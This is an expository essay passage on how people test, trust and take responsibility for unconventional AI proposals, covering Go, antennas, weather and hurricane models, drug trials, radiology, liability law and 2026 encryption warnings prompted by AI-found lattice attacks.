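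Mathematicians had started to discuss their own rules before the Yang–Mills committee asked for a policy. On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends using formal proofs to supplement existing practice and having subject experts guide the shared libraries of definitions. It also recommends that universities change what they reward, which could give people a reason to do the checking and explaining that volunteers did that autumn. But the participants left publication for a later meeting, so they did not decide how long anyone may hold back an AI's proof or who should see it first.

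## Checking by trial and track record in games, engineering, forecasting and medicine

People can check a machine's design for an antenna or a drug only by trying it out or by looking at how the machine's earlier proposals have done. A proof assistant cannot confirm that the antenna will work in orbit or that the drug will help a patient. Both kinds of check are easiest in games, and Go players have had ten years to decide what to make of AlphaGo's moves.

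### What Go and chess players learned from programs

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues studied 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they had KataGo choose its own best move and estimate the chance of winning with that move and with the player's. If KataGo's move would give a 52% chance and the player's move 49%, the player's move scores 97 out of 100.

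The players' scores hardly changed for 66 years. They began to climb after AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and other very strong programs appeared in 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game. Before AlphaGo, these new moves were about 0.61 points worse than comparable familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and new ones by about 1.11, which almost closed the gap.

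Professionals before 2016 therefore had some reason to be wary of new moves, since trying one hurt a player's chances on average. The programs made it much easier to find out which new moves were good. A player could put a strange move into a program at home, see the likely replies and lose nothing if the idea was bad.

Memorising the programs' moves doesn't explain all of the players' improvement. The roughly 60% of professionals' moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21. The players seem to have learned something general enough to use in positions they had never seen.

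The study can't prove that AlphaGo caused this, because it only compares one period with another. Shin and colleagues also do not settle whether trying new moves made the players better. The study used KataGo to rate the moves, so a player who learned to favor the same moves as a program would score well even where those moves were bad. This is probably a small problem, since KataGo is far stronger than any person.

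Go players worked out the lessons for themselves, whereas Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract the ideas of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, and teach them to people. They looked for patterns in the program's internal numbers associated with particular plans. They kept only patterns that contained information missing from human games and could be learned from examples by a second program. Then they chose chess positions to illustrate each one.

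Four grandmasters, all among the world's best players, chose moves in some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. Together they picked AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before studying the calculations and 24 of 52 afterwards. One grandmaster improved from none out of 12 to five, and another matched only one more move out of 16.

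In one position, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to draw a pawn forward, then withdrew the bishop. The pawn's advance left a weakness that would later make a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but called AlphaZero's version clever after seeing the calculations. The lesson did not always work. When the idea was to gain space instead of winning back a lost pawn, a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move before seeing any of its calculations, then missed its move in a new position afterwards.

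Luck alone is unlikely to explain an improvement from 13 to 24. But the second set of positions may have been easier, and no comparison group took both tests without the lesson. The researchers had also picked ideas that looked teachable. So the study shows that people can learn some of a machine's strange ideas, but it doesn't show how many.

Some of the failures suggest that a person can see a strange option and understand the case for it, yet not trust it enough to use it. In their notes on the final test, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on strategies they knew better.

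### An antenna, some chips and a detector nobody has built

NASA needed a small antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission to test new equipment on three small satellites. Its engineers used evolutionary algorithms, which start with many random designs, simulate each one, discard the worst and make new designs by altering and combining the best. The results looked like bent paperclips, according to SpaceRef's *‘Borg’ Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna*. No engineer would have drawn them, and nobody designing by hand could have tried so many shapes.

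An antenna's job is simple enough that engineers can test it by measuring how strongly it sends and receives in each direction, without knowing why a particular bend helps. Hornby, Globus and colleagues (2006) reported that laboratory measurements of an evolved antenna agreed well with the simulations. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) point out in *Human-competitive evolved antennas* that a second group was designing an antenna by conventional methods at the same time, so NASA could compare the evolved antenna with a conventional one.

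NASA changed the mission's requirements after engineers had built the two best designs and begun testing them for flight. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the engineers made small changes to the algorithms and evolved new antennas in about a month. The ST5 satellites launched on 22 March 2006, about three years after Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) described an earlier design in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA’s Space Technology 5 Mission*. NASA could not take the antenna back after launch, so it tested it on the ground. ST5 was also meant to try out new technology, which made an odd-looking part easier to accept than it would have been on a flagship mission.

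AI-designed wireless chips are at an earlier stage. In December 2024 Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a method for designing the parts of a chip that handle radio signals. A neural network predicts how a pattern of metal will behave, and an evolutionary algorithm searches for patterns that behave as required. The designs took hours instead of weeks, according to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*. Sengupta told The Engineer, in *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, that the structures look random and people "cannot really understand them, but they can work better".

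The group then had a handful of the designs made, and they worked (*Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips*). The neural network only approximates the physics, so a search that tries enough patterns may find one that looks good only because of the network's errors, like the engine parts that beat the record only in simulation. Making the chips was essential because a working chip rules this out for its design.

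By August 2025 Sengupta was leading a $10 million effort by government and industry to develop such methods, according to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025). Funding more research requires much less confidence than putting the chips in millions of phones. A manufacturer would also want to know how the chips age and what to change when one fails, and an engineer who cannot explain a layout may struggle to work out either.

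Physicists have tested the most ambitious of these engineering proposals only in simulation. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space from events such as collisions between black holes. Detectors such as LIGO in the United States find them by comparing laser light that has travelled along two arms, each four kilometres long. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Physical Review X* in 2025, Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used an algorithm to search through arrangements of lasers and mirrors. In simulation, some of the unusual designs it found beat the best known human plans for future detectors. The largest improvement would let a detector see about 3.7 times as far, and so survey 50 times the volume of space.

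Nobody has built one of these detectors. A full-size observatory costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes years, so physicists can't build a dozen and keep the best. They can test parts of a design in a laboratory and try to work out why it performs well. Krenn and colleagues identified the physical ideas behind their best designs. NASA's engineers could do without an explanation because they could measure the antenna itself. When a trial is too expensive, people have to rely much more on the explanation, which gives them a reason to think that the simulation is right before they spend the money.

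### How an AI model entered the daily forecast

An AI weather model produces the same kind of forecast as a conventional model, such as rain on Thursday, but without solving the equations that describe the atmosphere. Forecasters, who had spent decades improving those equations and the supercomputers that solve them, had to decide whether to trust forecasts made by an unfamiliar method.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an organisation of 35 countries, runs the leading physics-based weather model. Its AI model, AIFS, learned from weather records since 1979 to predict how the atmosphere changes over six hours. It repeats that prediction to forecast up to 15 days ahead. ECMWF ran AIFS four times a day from October 2023 and published the results, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). It made AIFS part of its regular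 service 16 months later, on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

ECMWF kept the physics-based model running beside AIFS. This was partly necessary, because AIFS trains on data that the older system helped to produce and starts each forecast from the same estimate of current conditions. Running both also let anyone who distrusted the new forecast use the old one, and provided a new comparison every day.

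In January 2025 the American Gulf Coast had snow of a kind expected about once in 100 years, and the forecasting model AIFS predicted it accurately four days ahead. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, take this as a sign that the model has learned some physics and is not only repeating its training data. One storm is little evidence, but it is the right kind of test, because people worry that a model trained on past weather will fail in new conditions.

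The same article acknowledges that the model forecasts small, extreme events poorly because ECMWF trained it to minimize the average squared error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns. Forecasting half a storm in both towns gives a smaller squared error on average than forecasting a full storm in one of them, even though half a storm in both won't happen. In July 2025 ECMWF added a version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts, which better show the range of possibilities.

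Other faults appeared once the model was in use. ECMWF released a new version in August 2025 to correct a problem with rainfall. In that year's hurricane season, AIFS predicted the paths of storms better than the physics-based model but had essentially no skill at predicting their strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error in strength by a factor of three when applied to the 2025 storms, but so far it works only for the single forecast, and forecasters rely more on the group of 51 forecasts. Forecasters could not have seen this weakness from the model's overall improvement of 20%, so they had to check it separately for each use.

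### Hurricane forecasters and DeepMind

The US National Hurricane Center, which issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, took up a model from Google DeepMind even faster. Google's engineers developed it in close contact with the centre's scientists and Colorado State University (Michigan Public, 2025). In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes 2024 and 2025 as a period of testing AI models and building trust in them. Forecasters began consulting the models in late June 2025. In 2026 the centre added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models into one forecast (The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

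The centre already had an agreed way to score a newcomer. After each season it compares where every forecast put a storm with where the storm went, and calculates

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline is a simple formula that uses only a storm's current motion and how past storms moved, so its error shows how hard the season was to forecast. Without it, every model would look good in an easy season. In 2025 the official two-day forecast for the Atlantic missed by 53 nautical miles on average and had a skill of 72%, which means the simple formula missed by about 190.

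*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the centre's results for 2025. The figures for 2026 are preliminary and come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

| Season | DeepMind against the official forecast: path | DeepMind against the official forecast: strength |
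|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2025 | Slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead | Worse at 12 and 96 hours, otherwise about level |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | Better from 48 to 120 hours ahead | Best single model up to 48 hours, but weaker than specialised hurricane models after that |
| Atlantic and Pacific, 2026 to 6 September | Better, by up to 30% at five days | About level |

The 2025 figures leave out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because DeepMind's model wasn't available for them. Franklin's 2026 figures come mostly from the Pacific and end before the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year, which arrived in October. Still, the model has beaten the official forecast of storm paths two seasons running. A DeepMind paper published in *Nature* in August 2026 found that the model's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts,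 according to The Straits Times.

Hogsett still maintains that the official forecast is the most skilful and consistent, better than any single model. His colleagues' report shows that this is too strong for storm paths in 2025. His argument about consistency is better. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, told The Straits Times that models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Officials can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and order it again.

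For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed past Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error in predicting the path, but its forecasts jumped about before they settled. Franklin thought the official forecast, which had shifted steadily eastward, was right about the path sooner. The standard score measures distance in miles and doesn't count how often a forecast changes, so a model can score best and still be less useful to a mayor.

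The official forecasters could also see DeepMind's forecast before they issued their own. When theirs was less accurate, they had either given DeepMind's too little weight or deliberately given up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, and the averages don't show which. In 2025 they could also blame inexperience, and forecasts from some AI models sometimes arrived late. Inexperience is a weaker excuse for a 30% gap in the second season.

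### A new drug and a second opinion on X-rays

Medicine's trial procedure is well established but slow. Insilico Medicine used AI to look for a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. One AI system proposed blocking a protein called TNIK, which no existing drug for the disease targets, and another designed a molecule to block it, which became the drug rentosertib.

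In June 2025, Insilico and its collaborators published the results of a phase 2a trial, an early test in patients, in *Nature Medicine*. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or to one of three doses for 12 weeks. The disease normally only gets worse, but the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out, on average, 98 millilitres more at the end than at the start. The 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

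It was also very uncertain. Given the published margins of error, patients on the drug could have gained an average of 11 to 186 millilitres, while those on the placebo could have had an average change between a loss of 116 and a gain of 76. By a rough calculation from these figures, the drug's advantage over the placebo could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 millilitres. The trial was mainly designed to test safety, and some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

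Rentosertib therefore still needed larger and longer trials before doctors could prescribe it. The trials behind nintedanib, an existing drug for the disease, followed more than 1,000 patients for a year. AI can shorten the search for a molecule, but trials still take a long time because the lungs scar slowly. However, regulators do not have to understand how the AI chose TNIK. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing exactly how it works, because trials showed that it works.

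A drug trial tests a single proposal, but a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays receives a new one with every patient, and the doctor has to decide each time how much to rely on it. For "Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence" (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history.

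The AI on its own was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and his colleagues traced this to radiologists giving the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and wrongly treating the two as independent.

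The second mistake is easy to make. Suppose that a patient has an even chance of having pneumonia, and that a shadow on the X-ray raises the chance to 80%. The AI also says 80%. If it used independent evidence, the two opinions together would justify a confidence of 94%. But if it used the same shadow, the chance is still 80%, and a radiologist who raises it to 94% has counted the shadow twice.

Agarwal and his colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital would usually do better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to have a radiologist use the AI's prediction. The finding comes from one type of scan and an AI tool that is now several years old, but it shows that a good track record isn't enough. Hurricane forecasters learn within five days whether they should have trusted the model, while a radiologist may never hear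 what happened to the patient, and so has little chance to learn when to give the AI more weight.

### What made these proposals easier to accept

The same few conditions repeatedly determine how far a strange proposal gets. The last row of the table applies them to a hypothetical economic policy.

| Proposal | How soon people learn the result | Quality of simulation | Can people undo it? | Comparison with the old method | Measure of success |
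|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange Go move | Within hours | Excellent | Yes, at the cost of a game | Familiar moves | Winning |
| ST5 antenna | Weeks, on the ground | Accurate | Not after launch | A conventional antenna, designed in parallel | Signal strength |
| Gravitational-wave detector | Years | Good, but no full-size test | Only at great expense | Human designs, in simulation | Sensitivity |
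| AI weather forecast | Days | Can forecast past weather | Yes | Both run every day | Error, but also steadiness |
| Rentosertib | Months for early signs, years for approval | Poor | Patients can stop, but some harm may last | A placebo group | Lung function and survival |
| Replacing a payroll tax with a land tax | Decades | Depends on disputed assumptions | Partly | Hardly possible for a whole country | Disputed |

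A proposal doesn't need all of them. NASA could not undo the launch, but it could test the antenna thoroughly beforehand. Drug developers have no good simulation of a human body, so they begin with small doses, few patients and a placebo group. Running the new method beside the old one, as ECMWF did for 16 months, is especially useful because people can collect evidence before anyone has to rely on the new one.

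Quick feedback also builds a track record. Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time on questions where a coin toss would be right half the time. It takes about 47 independent results to have an 80% chance of telling the adviser from the coin. The Hurricane Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025. Forecasts of the same storm tend to go wrong together, so they count for less than 240 independent results, but a few busy seasons are still enough to learn a lot about how accurate the forecasts are.

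Suppose an AI advises a country to replace its payroll tax with a tax on land, and predicts that this will make average incomes 5% higher in 30 years. At one result every 30 years, nobody could collect 47 results. The AI would also be obsolete long before the first result arrived. ECMWF replaced the first version of its model after six months, and one version's record is only partial evidence about the next.

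Simulation helps less here than it did with the antenna, because people change their behaviour when a policy changes, while metal behaves the same way whatever the design. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a model fitted to how people acted under the old rules may fail as soon as the government adopts new ones. An AI trained on a century of tax records would have this problem too, even if it predicted next year's revenue well under the present system.

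A few towns could try the tax first, and comparing them with similar towns would show some effects within a few years. But people who expect the trial to end after three years will not move house or build differently, and those changes are supposed to raise incomes in the long run. Businesses may also move between towns, which would make the tax look better or worse than if the whole country adopted it. If the government promises to make the trial permanent, the test becomes more realistic, but the government gives up much of its ability to undo the policy.

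Even 30 years of results might not settle the matter. If incomes were 5% higher, economists would still disagree about what they would have been under the old tax, because no one can observe the same decades under both taxes. More data could narrow that disagreement. But if average incomes rose while pensioners with large gardens lost their homes, people would also disagree about whether the policy had worked, and more data could not narrow that disagreement.

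The government can still test parts of the proposal. Before the trial starts, it could ask the AI to predict how land prices, building permits and employment in the trial towns will change within two years, and publish the predictions. A wrong prediction would be strong evidence against the AI's reasoning. A correct one would be weaker evidence in its favor if most economists had predicted the same thing, so the most useful predictions to check are those on which the AI and the economists disagree.

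## Who may act on a machine's proposal and who answers for it

A proposal that has passed its tests still needs somebody to act on it, and that person may have to defend the decision in court. If a doctor follows an AI's odd treatment plan and the patient gets worse, a lawyer will ask why the doctor did something no colleague would have done. The doctor could more easily defend giving the usual treatment, even if the patient got worse on it.

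### Why custom protects professionals

In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence usually has to show that the care fell below what competent doctors customarily provide. English courts have held since the Bolam case of 1957 that a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the treatment. A doctor who follows an unconventional proposal will struggle to use either defence.

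Following custom does not always protect people from liability. In 1932 an American appeals court held tug owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few owners supplied radios at the time. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington State found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, which the profession did not routinely give people her age. But the radio and the test were cheap, and people already knew they worked. By the time anyone could say the same of an AI's proposal, it would no longer be very unconventional.

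Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied the usual rule to AI in "Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence" (2019). They expected a doctor's liability to depend on whether the patient received standard care, whatever the AI had advised.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Care the patient receives | Expected result if the patient comes to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
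| Standard | Follows it | Standard | Not liable |
| Standard | Rejects it | Non-standard | Liable |
| Non-standard | Follows it | Non-standard | Liable |
| Non-standard | Rejects it | Standard | Not liable |

The last row includes cases in which the patient would have done better on the AI's plan. Suppose that standard care helps 50 patients in 100 and the AI's unusual plan would help 60. A doctor who always gives standard care has 50 bad outcomes, all easy to defend. A doctor who follows the AI has only 40, but each could lead to a lawsuit that the doctor would find hard to win. Price and his colleagues concluded that the law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway.

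### Whom mock jurors blame

Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested these expectations in "When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?" (2021). They asked a representative sample of 2,000 American adults to imagine they were jurors. Each participant read one of the four cases in the table, all of which ended in harm, and judged the doctor's decision.

When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed it more favourably than doctors who rejected it, as Price and his colleagues had expected. But when the AI recommended non-standard care, rejecting it gave doctors no similar protection. Participants seem to have given doctors credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI. A doctor who follows standard advice gets both kinds of credit, and one who rejects it gets neither. A doctor given non-standard advice gets one kind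 of credit whether they follow it or reject it.

This result is more encouraging for unconventional proposals than the table suggests. However, the participants read a short scenario alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also end before a jury decides them. Hospital lawyers may therefore keep recommending standard care even if jurors would be more forgiving.

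Michael Bernstein and colleagues found in a 2025 experiment that AI can also make people more likely to side against a doctor. Their 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms. Radiologists are supposed to report a visible bleed, so this AI was not recommending anything unconventional. But a correct warning from an AI leaves a record, and jurors who already know the warning was correct may underestimate how reasonable ignoring it seemed at the time.

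Court decisions offer little guidance so far. In 2024, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reviewed American cases about injuries involving software and found only a few dozen relevant ones, most of which concerned older kinds of software.

### What regulators ask of the people in charge

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI models that companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It asks a company to define the question and the model's role in answering it, assess the risk, plan and run tests of the model, record the results and decide whether the model is good enough for that role. The risk depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. In one of the FDA's examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening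 side effect. The FDA treats this as high risk, so the company would need strong evidence that the model works.

The FDA's draft guidance does not cover drug discovery, so a company doesn't have to use it to justify an AI's choice of a new target such as TNIK. Such guidance does not legally bind companies even in final form. A 2016 law is stricter about software that advises doctors, which can avoid regulation as a medical device only if, among other things, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A company that sells software giving opaque treatment advice therefore generally has to meet the FDA's rules for devices.

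Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act relies more on the person using the system. It covers "high-risk" AI, which includes many medical devices and systems for hiring or assessing credit. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, ignore or reverse an output and stop the system. A hospital that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

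These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules in July. They will apply to uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that rules of this kind work. In 2022 he examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are largely unable to do what the policies ask of them. The study in which radiologists gained no accuracy on average from an AI's predictions supports his argument. A law can authorize a doctor to overrule an AI without giving the doctor any way to tell when it is wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little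 control over.

The revised Product Liability Directive, another EU law, moves some of the liability to manufacturers. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if one is likely but the technology is too complex for an injured person to prove it without excessive difficulty. A hospital may be more willing to try an unusual proposal if the developer shares the cost of failure.

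### Rules that people voted for

When a proposal binds everyone, as a tax does, the people it affects have a claim to take part in the decision, because they can't each refuse it the way a patient can refuse a treatment. This was Danaher's point about legitimacy, and two groups of researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, have tested ways to involve people in such decisions.

In "Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI" (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues used a game for four players. Each player starts with some coins and chooses how many to put in a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule decides how to share it out. Suppose one player has ten coins and contributes five, while the other three have four each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. Equal shares would give each player 6.8 coins. Paying players in proportion to the number of coins they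 contributed would give the richer player 8 and the others 6.4 each. Paying them in proportion to the fraction of their coins they contributed would give the richer player about 3.9 and the others about 7.8 each.

Koster and his colleagues trained simulated players on the choices and votes of real people, then had an AI search for a rule that would win the simulated players' votes. The AI's rule took account of how much players could afford and returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half their coins. Real people then played under this rule and a rival rule and voted on which to use again. The AI's rule won a majority of votes against each of three conventional rules.

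In a later study of a similar problem (2025), Koster and another team had an AI share out a resource that lasts only if people give some back. The AI's rule sustained the resource better than the simpler rules they tried. The researchers then studied how it worked and wrote a similar rule that they could explain. This rule also gave good results, and players preferred it to the AI's.

In "AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation" (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues asked 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, in small groups, to write down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the statement that would win an election based on those predicted rankings, then revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred the system's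 statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the views of group members tended to move closer together.

People may still not want an AI to do this. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a public discussion run by AI than one run by people and expected the AI-run one to be worse. Tessler's participants had already agreed to take part and judged statements they had read, so they could like the results of a process that many other people would avoid.

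Even accurate forecasts leave some questions for voters to decide. A government could correctly forecast what a land tax would do to average incomes and still not know how much weight to give a pensioner who has to sell her house. People who lose a fair vote on such a question also have a reason to accept the result, which they would not have if an expert had imposed it, and they can campaign to reverse it.

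However, a majority can approve a rule that rests on a false prediction or exploits the minority. Koster's players could try both rules before they voted. Voters choosing a land tax would have to rely on a forecast, so it is important that they can examine the evidence behind it.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

In December 2026 the US government asked organisations to speed up an expensive change, partly because of evidence that almost nobody outside the government and a few companies could see.

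Banks, websites and messaging apps depend on public-key cryptography, in which anyone can use a public key to lock a message but only the holder of a private key can unlock it. The private key stays secret because finding it requires an impractically long calculation. Breaking RSA, the oldest widely used system, requires finding the prime factors of a huge number, and breaking elliptic-curve cryptography requires solving a problem about points on a curve. A large enough quantum computer could do both. Nobody has built one, but NIST, the US standards institute, has approved "post-quantum" replacements in preparation.

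Two of these replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker has to solve a problem such as finding the grid point closest to a given position. The standards use grids with a repeating algebraic structure because such grids need less data, but an attacker might exploit that structure.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results from unreleased Claude models, including a quantum attack on some of these structured lattices. The company had shared drafts two weeks earlier with several cryptographers, whose review is the newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG)'s *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It explains that the computation the attack needs grows much more slowly than expected as the structured parts of the lattice get larger, but that for the standards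 in use the attack is far slower than older ones.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Let *n* be the size of each structured part, and suppose the old attack takes 2 to the power *n*/2 steps, while the new one takes 2 to the power 20 × (log₂ *n*)². At *n* = 256, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one 2¹²⁸⁰, so the new attack is useless. At *n* = 8,192, the old attack takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the new one 2³³⁸⁰, so the new attack is faster, though still impossible to carry out. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain security by using more structured parts instead of larger ones.

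CIRG estimated, with help from AI models, that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations (a 302-digit number) would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. Anthropic also published a Lean formalisation of its main claims, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. Lean can confirm such claims but cannot show whether somebody will find an attack that needs fewer operations, and CIRG expects improvements soon. CIRG still recommended continuing the move to post-quantum systems, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer operations.

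By then the rumours had been spreading for days. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 27 November about a coming theoretical breakthrough that would not endanger systems in use. Two days later an Anthropic engineer linked to the review group's website, which people took as a hint. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, Schneier (2026) pointed out that even a result that astonishes cryptographers may be very far from breaking real traffic.

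Nobody has published the second set of discoveries. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office issued a joint statement, available from the NSA. They wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the systems. In a separate release the same day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move immediately.

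In Anthropic's two-sentence *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the government, urged organisations to move "as soon as possible" and offered to help. They did not mention any discovery.

The government's two messages are compatible. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam explains that they concern different questions. Spies can collect encrypted messages now and read them years later. If a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years and the hospital needs five years to replace its encryption, the old encryption must hold for 25 years from now to protect the records encrypted just before the change. An attack that threatens nobody this month could still make it unlikely that the encryption will last that long.

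### Guesses, markets and critics

Outsiders tried to work out the secret from the NSA's instructions, which told operators to look for several unapproved systems, including most elliptic curves other than two large ones. *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who concluded that someone had found an attack on widely used 256-bit curves. Valsorda also noticed that the NSA now allowed a combination of old and new encryption that it had previously advised against, apparently because the combination was already widely available.

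This inference is reasonable, but the evidence is ambiguous. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA did not say the listed systems were weak, and none of them had approval for national security systems anyway. The agency might have published nearly the same list without any new attack. Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him one of the 256-bit curves was "broken", a word that cryptographers also use for attacks too slow to carry out.

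People who might have known more gave different advice. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had been briefed and the matter was serious. He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, while the NSA suggested larger versions of RSA as a stopgap. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. On 3 December NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older ones, but it didn't name an affected system either.

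Bitcoin fell by about 12% that day. The Block attributes the panic mainly to Anthropic's lattice papers, along with the official statements and Prince's posts. Anyone who sold because of the lattice papers had misunderstood them, since Bitcoin uses an elliptic curve and no lattices. The rumours about 256-bit curves were a better reason to sell, because Bitcoin's curve is that size. Nobody can tell from the price how many people sold for each reason.

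Binji Pande of EthLabs, which works on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, called the companies' statement a "big comms failure". He summarised the message as "we know something, it's bad, we can't tell you", and said this could never happen on Ethereum because its developers work in public. That claim goes too far, because although developers can plan a repair in public, publishing a working attack before people have moved their money would mainly help thieves. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin described the user-facing side of the repair as fairly straightforward and said most of the remaining work was on moving wallets.

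Soghoian was more worried about who knows the secret. As he understands it, the experts who have seen the findings had to promise not to discuss them, and they risk losing access to further information if they do. Part of the NSA's job is to break codes, and it has a record of weakening encryption standards, so many cryptographers do not trust it. He raised the possibility that the agency already knew about the weaknesses and had been exploiting them, but he offered no evidence.

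### When to act on evidence that others cannot see

Much of the case for changing encryption does not depend on the undisclosed discoveries. CIRG gave public reasons for continuing, and a presidential order in June had already set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the government's most important systems. The discoveries mainly affect how much faster the change should happen.

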